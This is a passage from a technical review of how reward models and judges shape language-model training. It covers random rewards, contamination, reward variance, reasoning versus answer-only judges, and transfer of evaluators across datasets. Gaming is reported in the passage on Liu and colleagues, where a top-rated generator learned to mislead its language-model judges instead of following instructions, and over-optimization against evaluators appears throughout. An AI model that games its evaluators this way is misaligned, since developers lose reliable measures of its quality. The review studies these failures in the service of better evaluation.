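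Their strongest evidence for the value of correct labels comes from pass@$k$, the share of problems that a generator solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Training on wrong labels raised pass@1 but lowered pass@$k$ for larger $k$, by up to 6.1 points compared with the untrained model. The generator became more consistent but lost some solutions it could find before. Training on correct labels raised pass@$k$ at every $k$ tested. If reinforcement learning could only make a generator more consistent, correct labels shouldn't have helped at large $k$. They may still have worked by making very rare solutions common enough to find, however.

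Outside mathematics, Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 62% that contained errors. Five models scored 5% to 12% lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang also tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction on mathematics with half the labels wrong. It did no better than plain GRPO, perhaps because it relies on errors being unrelated to the question.

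### Contaminated test problems

Qwen2.5-Math may have seen the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. If so, random rewards could have brought out remembered answers instead of a good method. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues this, and Chen and colleagues call the contamination it found substantial.

The competition results in *Spurious Rewards* support the suspicion of memorization. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, and ground-truth rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, none of the poor rewards gained more than 4.5 points, and the ground truth had a clear advantage. The two competitions are similar in style and difficulty, so the smaller gains on AIME 2025 are hard to explain without memorization. But each competition has only 30 problems, so a difference of six points is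 about two problems.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't explain the gains, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is also potentially contaminated and barely improved in their experiments. This shows at most that contamination isn't enough by itself to produce them. Their best example of a gain outside the Qwen family is the distilled Llama model, and they note that the models it came from are also contaminated on MATH-500, so the experiment can't show that random rewards work on problems a generator has never seen.

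*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. But switching to Python could also lead the model to correctly answer a question it had never seen, so this definition assumes part of what the study sets out to explain.

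Memorization and better habits probably both contributed. Forcing the generator to write Python improved its score without any training, but Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped writing Python when they retold familiar problems as different stories, which suggests memorization. Either way, the random reward taught the generator no mathematics. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* states that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

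### Why some generators can use weak supervision

If weak rewards only bring out what a generator already knows, its pretraining should affect how well it learns from them. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, using Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They weakened the supervision by using as few as eight training problems, by replacing up to 90% of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, or by dropping the correct answers and rewarding the model for its confidence or for agreeing with its own majority vote.

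The Qwen models still performed well on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. The Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did the Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models trained on mathematics, and rewarding confidence made every generator collapse.

Rahman and colleagues link these differences to how quickly a generator's training reward saturates. They define saturation as the first step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its highest value. The table shows results from training on eight mathematics problems with correct labels. SCP-Hard, a set of science problems, tests whether the learning transfers.

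| Generator | Steps to saturation | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Gain on SCP-Hard by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Llama got the training problems right much sooner but improved less on new ones. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it was memorizing the answers. In the runs with corrupted labels, its training reward rose almost equally fast regardless of how many labels were wrong, which suggests that it could learn to produce an answer without reasoning that supports it.

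The gains are harder to compare because the models may have started from very different scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 3.0% on MATH-500 and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct at 36.8%. If they started near those scores here, part of Qwen's larger gain may come from learning to present an answer at all. Slow saturation is also only a rough guide to the size of the gain, since Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated sooner than its mathematics-trained version but gained slightly more on MATH-500.

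To test for memorization more directly, the researchers used a language model to check whether each response's reasoning supported its answer. It labeled responses as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, depending on whether the reasoning was consistent with the answer and sufficient to justify it. In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct responses were aligned than of Qwen's. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain its failure.

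This measure works less well in the other two subjects. In science, nearly all the models had high alignment, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama were about equal. Rahman and colleagues found a consistent difference only when they measured variety among the aligned responses alone. This combined measure fits all three subjects, but it needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it.

Their better evidence comes from changing the generator before reinforcement learning. They took the base version of Llama3.2-3B and pretrained some copies further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned the copies on 43,500 problems, using full reasoning traces or only final solutions. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on each copy with eight problems, with 70% wrong labels, and with majority voting.

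Copies with both the extra pretraining and the reasoning traces learned best under all three kinds of weak supervision. Reasoning traces alone gave modest gains with eight problems and with majority voting, but not with wrong labels. Extra pretraining followed by training on solutions alone helped a little with wrong labels and failed with the other two. The traces also raised the share of responses whose reasoning supported the answer.

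This is good evidence that a generator's earlier training affects how much it gains from a given weak reward. It also fits the finding that random rewards improved R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had already learned from reasoning traces, but made ordinary Llama models worse. The experiment doesn't prove that faithful reasoning is the cause, since the traces also taught the model to write longer answers and probably taught it some mathematics.

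It also does not show that the reward was uninformative. Even when 70% of the labels are wrong, a well-prepared generator may be better at learning from the 30% that are right.

### Control runs that separate elicitation from information

The most useful control is a run that replaces the evaluator's scores with coin flips and changes nothing else. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines. A natural way to use one is to calculate how much of the benefit of correct rewards the weak reward provides beyond the random one:

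$$\text{information share} = \frac{\text{weak} - \text{random}}{\text{clean} - \text{random}}.$$

In *Spurious Rewards*, majority voting produced 93% of the gain from correct answers when measured from the untrained model. Measured from the random-reward run, its share is $(27.1 - 21.4)/(29.1 - 21.4)$, or 74%. Changing the baseline makes much less difference in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, where the verifier with a $J$ of zero, in effect a coin flip, raised the score by only 0.6 points. The verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs produced 40% of the clean verifier's gain when measured from the starting model and 35% when measured from the coin-flip run. Elicitation therefore explains very little of their result.

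A single run with random rewards isn't enough, because the results of such runs vary so much. In *Spurious Rewards*, the format reward even did worse than the coin flip, so its share would be negative. The control also has to use the same training prompts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics problems. When it trained on prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, random rewards hardly helped on MATH and lowered its AMC score.

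Trying better prompts on the untrained model is a check that takes less compute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results. They argue that training should at least beat what careful prompting achieves without it. By that standard, 15 of the 21.4 points gained with random rewards needed no training.

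Testing several model families shows whether a result is specific to one model. The lack of such tests is a serious gap in the literature, because the studies in Gupta and Joshi's review rely heavily on Qwen. Each family also needs a run with correct rewards for comparison, since a model that learns nothing from a weak reward may be unable to learn the task from any reward.

The test problems should be new to the generator, either written after its pretraining ended or freshly generated, as Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic problems were. If a weak reward beats random rewards on these problems in several model families, and raises pass@$k$ as well as pass@1, it has probably contributed information of its own.

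## Whether an evaluator's test accuracy predicts the generator it will train

Developers often pick the evaluator with the highest accuracy on a fixed test set, because measuring accuracy takes little computing, while comparing the generators that evaluators produce takes a full training run for each one. This choice makes sense only if more accurate evaluators also train better generators. In several experiments, however, the less accurate of two evaluators trained the better generator, and researchers disagree about why.

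### An early claim that moderate accuracy is best

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train generators on QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. The generators were three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, all with under a billion parameters. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the accuracy of these reward models by stopping their training after anywhere from 2 to several thousand steps. Three further reward models then scored the trained generators.

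| Quality judged | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the model that scored the generators |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The best generators came from reward models of moderate accuracy, and the researchers concluded that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

But none of these reward models was highly accurate, so the experiment compares mediocre reward models with slightly better ones. The models that scored the generators were barely more accurate than the best reward models in the test. They were wrong on 22% to 30% of cases, which could easily have changed which generator came first. A reward model of middling accuracy was also more likely than the most accurate one to produce the best generator by chance. If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of ten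 reward models would produce the best generator only one time in ten.

The overfitting explanation is doubtful too, because the accuracies come from held-out test sets, where ordinary overfitting would have lowered them. Besides changing accuracy, longer training usually makes a classifier's scores more extreme. The reward model that trained the best generator gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. The design can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the spread of scores.

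In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) varied accuracy by training ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the reference evaluator for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs to compare. More accurate reward models generally produced better generators, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means that two orderings match exactly. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different generators. Under PPO, picking the most accurate reward model worked about as well as always getting the second-best generator of the nine.

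*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar difference between best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted best-of-$n$ results, but reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the reward model and the generator came from the same model lineage. Best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of the responses, which accuracy measures, while reinforcement learning can also depend on how far apart the scores are.

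### Two reward models with the same ranking

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical account of why the distance between scores matters. They define the reward variance for a prompt as

$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)^2\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the generator's own outputs. It is high when the reward model clearly separates the outputs that the generator is likely to write.

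For example, a prompt might have only three possible outputs, A, B and C, ordered from best to worst. Reward models P and Q both rank them correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. A weak generator rarely produces A, and a strong one rarely produces C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Score from P | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Score from Q | 1 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Novice generator's probabilities | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
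| Advanced generator's probabilities | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

For the novice, the average score from P is $0.02 + 0.49 \times 0.9 - 0.49 = -0.029$, and the variance is

$$0.02(1.029)^2 + 0.49(0.929)^2 + 0.49(0.971)^2 \approx 0.91.$$

The average score from Q is −0.911, and the variance is

$$0.02(1.911)^2 + 0.49(0.011)^2 + 0.49(0.089)^2 \approx 0.08.$$

To see what this does to training, suppose the generator has one adjustable number per output and turns these numbers into probabilities. The gradient of the expected reward for output $y$ is then $\pi(y)(r(y) - \bar r)$. If all the likely outputs have nearly the same score, every gradient is close to zero, and training barely changes the generator. Researchers describe such an objective as flat. The true quality $R$ initially rises at the rate

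$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y) - \bar r)(R(y) - \bar R).$$

| Generator | Variance under P | Variance under Q | Initial gain in quality under P | Initial gain in quality under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.229 | 0.014 |
| Advanced | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.014 | 0.229 |

The novice improves about 17 times faster with P than with Q, because it mostly has to learn that B is better than C, and Q scores those two almost the same. The advanced generator has to learn that A is better than B, so it improves 17 times faster with Q. No test of the reward models alone could show which is better, because that depends on the generator.

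Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows learning in general. For an ordinary language model, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where the variance is measured at the start of training and averaged over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten. For the simpler kind of generator in the example, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model trains the generator faster because it scores one excellent output much higher than everything else.

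GRPO weakens this argument because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If an advanced generator writes a group that contains only As and Bs, P and Q produce the same advantages. Small score differences can still be a problem with a learned reward model, because its random errors may be larger than the differences, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies both.

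### Testing the variance explanation

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with a large public reward model as the reference evaluator. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the generator and other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the reference evaluator's scores without changing their order. They first put all the reward models on a common scale, and the training algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation.

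| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the generator's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed reference | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Reference itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

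The squeezed reference evaluator improved the generator much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with a learned reward model raised the reference score faster than training on the reference score directly. This advantage was temporary, because with longer training the gains from a learned reward model plateaued earlier and the generator was sometimes over-optimized.

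After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs. These figures come from only six reward models, including one that the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the generator's own outputs, so either property could explain their results. The squeezed evaluator shows that variance can matter by itself, but not that it explains most differences between real reward models.

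The results for the five ordinary reward models also suggest a simpler remedy, measuring accuracy on the generator's own outputs. Wen, Lou and colleagues tried this and found little benefit. The correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, but the correlation with best-of-$n$ results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. For PPO, testing whether the reward model could tell very good responses from average ones helped more, presumably because training soon moves the generator into that range.

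In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama generators, and the best reward model varied with the generator. High variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward model is accurate. One of the four reward models had the highest variance for every generator and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but the true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

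Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their judges check a response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Most of the judges are probes, small classifiers that read a frozen language model's internal state. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter generator on science questions with GRPO, changing only the judge. GPT-4o scored the final generators and provided the reference labels, and F1 measures each judge's agreement with those labels.

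| Judge | F1 on the test set | Generator's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model that writes its verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge trained the worst generator, though every judge's generator improved on its starting point. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes gave many responses nearly the maximum reward, so GRPO had little difference in reward to learn from. This fits the variance explanation. However, they refitted the winning probe on fewer examples before using it as a reward, so its F1 score was measured on a slightly different judge. The table also covers only one generator and one kind of task, and the differences between judges could partly reflect chance variation in training.

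### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

The October 2026 study *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, compares two kinds of language-model judge in creative writing. An answer-only judge reads two stories and immediately names the better one. A reasoning judge writes out its thinking first. Raychev and colleagues built the experiment in three stages:

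1. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. This answer-only model became the reference judge.
2. The reference judge relabeled other pairs of human stories, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on these labels. Answer-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the label. Reasoning judges learned by GRPO, with a reward for the correct verdict.
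3. Each small judge trained a generator through online DPO. The judge compared each pair of stories in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which its verdicts canceled out.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on the test set at every size. But when judge and generator both had 4 billion parameters, the generator trained by the answer-only judge reached a peak Elo rating of 961, compared with 803 for the one trained by the reasoning judge. A lead of 158 points corresponds to winning about 71% of head-to-head comparisons.

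The next table shows the difference in peak rating for all eight settings. Positive numbers mean answer-only judges did better. The ratings come from a separate fit that includes all the generators, so the 4B gap differs slightly.

| Generator | Judge | Difference in Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to +49) |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (+43 to +176) |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to +104) |
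| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (+104 to +239) |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (+49 to +241) |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to +143) |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (+128 to +488) |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (+158 to +573) |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, but only five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs. Ratings can change a lot within a run, with one generator gaining 128 points in ten steps, so a peak rating may be partly luck. Averaging each run's five best ratings reduces this problem, and answer-only judges still do better in seven settings, with an average lead of 107 points across all eight.

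Reward variance can't explain this result directly, because online DPO uses only the judge's choice between two stories, not how far apart their scores are. More likely, the judges behaved differently on stories unlike those in the test set. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B reasoning judge rated the generator it was training higher and higher, while that generator's reference rating fell from 803 to 501. Across all settings, generators trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

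Among reasoning judges saved at different points in training, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better generator than the same judge did 50 steps later, when its accuracy was 82.3%. This comparison keeps the format and training method the same, but it involves only one pair of checkpoints.

### A larger judge still helps

The same experiments give little support for relying on a small judge. With a 4B generator, increasing the answer-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719, a gap that corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons. The smaller judge was already as large as the generator, so the benefit of a bigger judge doesn't stop when the two match in size. In a fit to all the results, each doubling of the answer-only judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 rating points, and each doubling of the generator's size with a gain of 176.

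Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less regularly. The 8B reasoning judge trained a slightly better generator than the 14B one.

### How far to trust the reversal

All these ratings depend on the reference judge, which agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of pairs. Those stories were written by people, and nobody knows how well the judge matches readers' preferences on stories from a generator trained for hundreds of steps. With a 4B judge and a 4B generator, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only run opened with the same line. Human readers would probably dislike this, but the reference judge compares only two stories at a time, so it can't penalize repetition across prompts.

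The reference judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning, like the smaller judges that did best. Those judges may share its errors, and a generator that learned to exploit the shared errors would get a high reference rating. To check for this, Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from each kind of training on 80 prompts. It chose the answer-only side on 42 of them (52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%), a result they call inconclusive.

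The Elo gaps of 135 and 269 points in the two settings imply that the answer-only side should win about 69% and 82% of comparisons. With the new judge, it won 42.5% and 62.5%, and both predictions lie above the intervals for those figures. This suggests that the reference judge overestimates the advantage of the answer-only judges, but it isn't proof, because the Elo gaps are also uncertain.

The reasoning judges in the comparison also learned by GRPO, while the answer-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning, so the difference in training method could be responsible for the whole result. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, provide evidence that training method matters a great deal. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before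 it gives a score. They then used the Qwen3 judges to train generators on general instructions.

Their results were the opposite of those in the October study. Generators trained by answer-only judges of every size over-optimized. Generators trained by reasoning judges kept rising in the reference ratings, but only if the judges had first learned to copy the reference judge's written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, as in the October study, led to the same over-optimization as answer-only judges. Yet on the static test, the copying stage raised the 4B judge's agreement with the reference judge by less than one point, from 85.1 to 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

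"Success" here means only a high rating from gpt-oss-120b. The researchers read the outputs of one of the highest-rated generators and found that it had learned to mislead language-model judges instead of following the instructions well. The same outputs also fooled a different judge on a public benchmark.

In both studies, the judges most like the reference judge did best. Answer-only judges did best when the reference judge gave only answers, and reasoning judges did best when they had learned to reason like the reference judge. We therefore can't tell from either study which kind of judge would train a generator that people prefer.

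### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also score well on a test by relying on a feature that correlates with quality, such as neat formatting, which a generator can then exploit. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning judges whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Training an 8-billion-parameter generator with one judge steadily improved its performance, while training it with the other made its performance collapse, even though the reward rose in both runs.

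The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each judge's stated reasons matched a reference explanation. On one benchmark, the judge that caused the collapse gave poor reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other judge. Across a larger group of judges, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained generator. The correlation rose to 0.92 to 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound.

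Those high correlations come from a small group that includes judges the team had trained to give better reasons, so they need to be confirmed on judges from other teams. The correlations for accuracy are low partly because the judges were about equally accurate. On one benchmark, they all scored between 73% and 76%, and differences that small can't predict much.

The narrow range helps reconcile these studies with the stronger correlations that Wen, Lou and colleagues found. Large differences in accuracy do matter. In the October study, training the 4B reasoning judge raised its accuracy from about 60% to 83%, and the peak rating of its generator was 803, compared with 542 for the untrained judge. Among judges that are already fairly accurate, other properties can easily outweigh a gap of a few points. Static accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting bad evaluators, but a poor way to choose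 between good ones. (All these figures also assume test data similar to the judge's training data, and accuracy on unfamiliar datasets is a separate problem.)

### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

The October study would be much easier to interpret if it separated the judge's format from its training method. Researchers could train four judges from the same base model and the same labels. Two would reason and two would only answer, and within each pair, one would be trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by GRPO. Each judge should then train several generators with different random seeds. People who don't know which judge trained each generator should rate outputs from training steps chosen in advance, so that the result doesn't depend on a learned reference judge or a chance peak in scores.

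The researchers should also collect human labels on pairs of outputs from several stages of training and measure each judge's accuracy on them. If that accuracy predicts which generator people prefer, the problem is the fixed test sets, and developers could solve it by testing judges on fresh outputs. If two judges stay equally accurate throughout training and still produce very different generators, then accuracy is the wrong measure. A further run could test the effect of reward variance by compressing one judge's scores without changing their order and training with an algorithm that doesn't rescale them.

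## Whether an evaluator trained on one dataset works on another

Labels are expensive, so developers would like to collect them once and reuse the resulting evaluator on other datasets. Whether this works depends partly on how the new data differs from the training data. It may cover the same task but come from different prompts and annotators, contain harder problems, or be in another language.

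Researchers use two tests to check whether an evaluator works on a new dataset. The one that is easier to run measures the evaluator's agreement with reference labels on a fixed set of outputs from the new data. The other uses the evaluator as a reward on the new data and checks whether the generator improves. This test is harder to pass because the outputs also change during training. For models that judge mathematical reasoning, *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a shift in the questions from a shift in the reasoning steps, which look different when another model writes them. Reinforcement learning can shift the steps even if the questions stay the same.

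### Three datasets of helpfulness, three of harmlessness

Le and colleagues used the agreement test on preference data. They used Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback for helpfulness, and Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL for harmlessness. Datasets for the same quality can differ a lot. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 instead of people.

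The researchers trained a weak supervisor on half of one dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a strong student on those labels. They then tested both models on all three datasets for that quality. They did this with a Llama pair (1 and 8 billion parameters) and a Qwen pair (1.7 and 8 billion), which gave 12 students and 24 tests of a student on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The table shows accuracy for the Llama models that learned from HelpSteer3, with a comparison in the last row.

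| Llama reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B supervisor, original labels | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| 8B student, supervisor's labels | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| 8B model, original labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |
| 8B model, original labels from the dataset in each column | 79.34 | 72.64 | 77.31 |

On Anthropic Helpful, the student is barely better than guessing. Replacing the weak labels with the original HelpSteer3 labels raises its accuracy only to 61%, compared with the 73% that labels from Anthropic Helpful would give. Over all 24 transfers, students trained in the ordinary way scored 6.37 points below models trained on the target dataset. Changing the dataset accounts for 5.22 of those points, and the weak labels account for the other 1.15.

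Le and colleagues measure how much a student improves on its supervisor with three metrics. If $A_s$ and $A_w$ are the accuracies of the student and the weak supervisor, $S$ is the source dataset and $T$ is the target, then

$$\text{source gain} = A_s(S) - A_w(S), \qquad \text{target gain} = A_s(T) - A_w(T),$$

$$\text{net transfer} = \text{target gain} - \max(0,\, -\text{source gain}).$$

The student in the table has a source gain of 1.71 points and target gains of 1.46 and 4.80. Its net transfer equals its target gain because it didn't get worse on the source. In SEAM, another method, the strong model writes reasons and the weak one picks the label. A SEAM student trained on HelpSteer3 gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer was −5.72. Penalizing the source loss makes sense for an evaluator that has to work on both datasets. A developer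 who only needs an evaluator for Anthropic Helpful might still prefer the SEAM student, since its 62.91% accuracy there was the highest of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

A strong student's advantage over its supervisor usually carries over to new datasets. Ordinary students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 transfers, and their average gain was larger on the target datasets (2.4 points) than on the source datasets (1.2). But a gain on the source dataset doesn't guarantee a gain on another. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained 3.09 points there and nothing on RAIL. Even when the student beats its supervisor, both can be poor judges of the new data.

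The inflated PGR of 1,537.5% mentioned earlier came from a Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with an extra loss that encourages confident predictions. The test set had 1,222 pairs, so the 0.08-point gap between supervisor and ceiling amounts to one pair, while scores varied by about half a point between training runs. If the ceiling model had got two more pairs wrong, the PGR would have been −1,537.5%. Despite its high PGR, the same student failed to transfer to Anthropic Harmless, where it scored 0.39 points below its supervisor.

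### Anchoring the student to its pretrained representations

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset distorts general features that the strong model learned in pretraining. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this training and penalizes the student for moving away from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}} + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y^a,\, y^b\}} \frac{1}{d\,T_y} \sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \big\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \big\rVert^2.$$

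The first term is the usual loss on the supervisor's labels. In the second, $h_t$ is the list of $d$ numbers that the student's last layer computes at token $t$ of a response, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's list, and $T_y$ is the length of the response. At the chosen setting, $\lambda = 0.0001$, moving every number by 10 adds only 0.02 to the loss on a pair, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing. Stronger anchoring worked less well because it kept the student from learning the task. The method added about 14% to training time in one typical run, and it adds no computation after training.

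Anchoring raised the accuracy of the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 from 54.42% to 61.15% on Anthropic Helpful and from 68.69% to 71.82% on UltraFeedback. Across all the experiments, it was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods, but that count overstates its advantage. The comparisons cover source gain, target gain and net transfer, and the last two are always equal for anchored students because these students never fell below their supervisors on the source data. Several entries also don't match the paper's table of accuracies, which gives a count of 36. On target accuracy alone, anchoring was best in 11 of 24 transfers. On unfamiliar datasets, it improved accuracy over ordinary training by an average of about 0.9 points.

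Simpler restraints provided part of the benefit of anchoring. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, stopping early raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 3.80 points, while anchoring raised it to 8.19. On UltraFeedback, penalizing weight changes directly produced a larger gain than anchoring (9.03 points against 7.93), but a smaller one on Anthropic Helpful.

Some students still scored below their supervisors when tested on a different dataset. The anchored Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful. The same strong model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels also scored 1.03 points below that supervisor, so the two datasets probably reward different things, which learning HelpSteer3's preferences more faithfully cannot fix.

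Le and colleagues took a step toward the second test by using their Llama reward models to choose the best of four responses from UltraFeedback. Guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. The anchored model trained on HelpSteer3 succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for one trained on UltraFeedback itself. The transferred evaluator was clearly useful, but Le and colleagues didn't train a generator with it, so we don't know whether one would have exploited its errors.

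In those experiments, the supervisor labeled data like its own training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. When a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs had to label corrupted ones, the strong student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption. Weak models trained with different random seeds also varied more in accuracy on unfamiliar data, so the paper's method, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. The student could simply give the most weight to the supervisor it already resembles, so it first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. The best supervisor usually ended up with the most weight. On preference tasks, such as labeling harmlessness data with supervisors trained on helpfulness,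 Jeon and colleagues report a 33% improvement over the best alternative. But weighting can't correct a mistake that all the supervisors share.

### From easy problems to hard ones

People can often label easy problems reliably even when they can't label hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether an evaluator trained only on easy problems can improve a generator on hard ones. They worked with MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5, using solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only questions for levels 4 and 5.

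They built three kinds of evaluator:

- For the outcome reward model, they sampled 32 solutions to each easy problem and labeled each by its final answer.
- The process reward model predicts whether each line of a solution is correct. Its labels came either from people, in a dataset called PRM800K, or from Math-Shepherd, which estimates them automatically by completing the solution many times from each step.
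- The combined model trained on both kinds of data.

A process reward model scores each step, so its scores must be combined into one score for the whole solution. The researchers used the lowest step score to pick a single best solution. They used the product of the step scores for weighted voting, in which each sampled solution votes for its answer with a weight equal to its score. If the steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the lowest score is 0.5 and the product is about 0.41.

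Weighted voting beat a simple majority vote, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5% on a test set of 500 problems, while majority voting over 256 solutions gave generators of that size at most 46.0% when they had trained on easy problems alone. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator trained on easier problems also improved the 34-billion-parameter generator's results.

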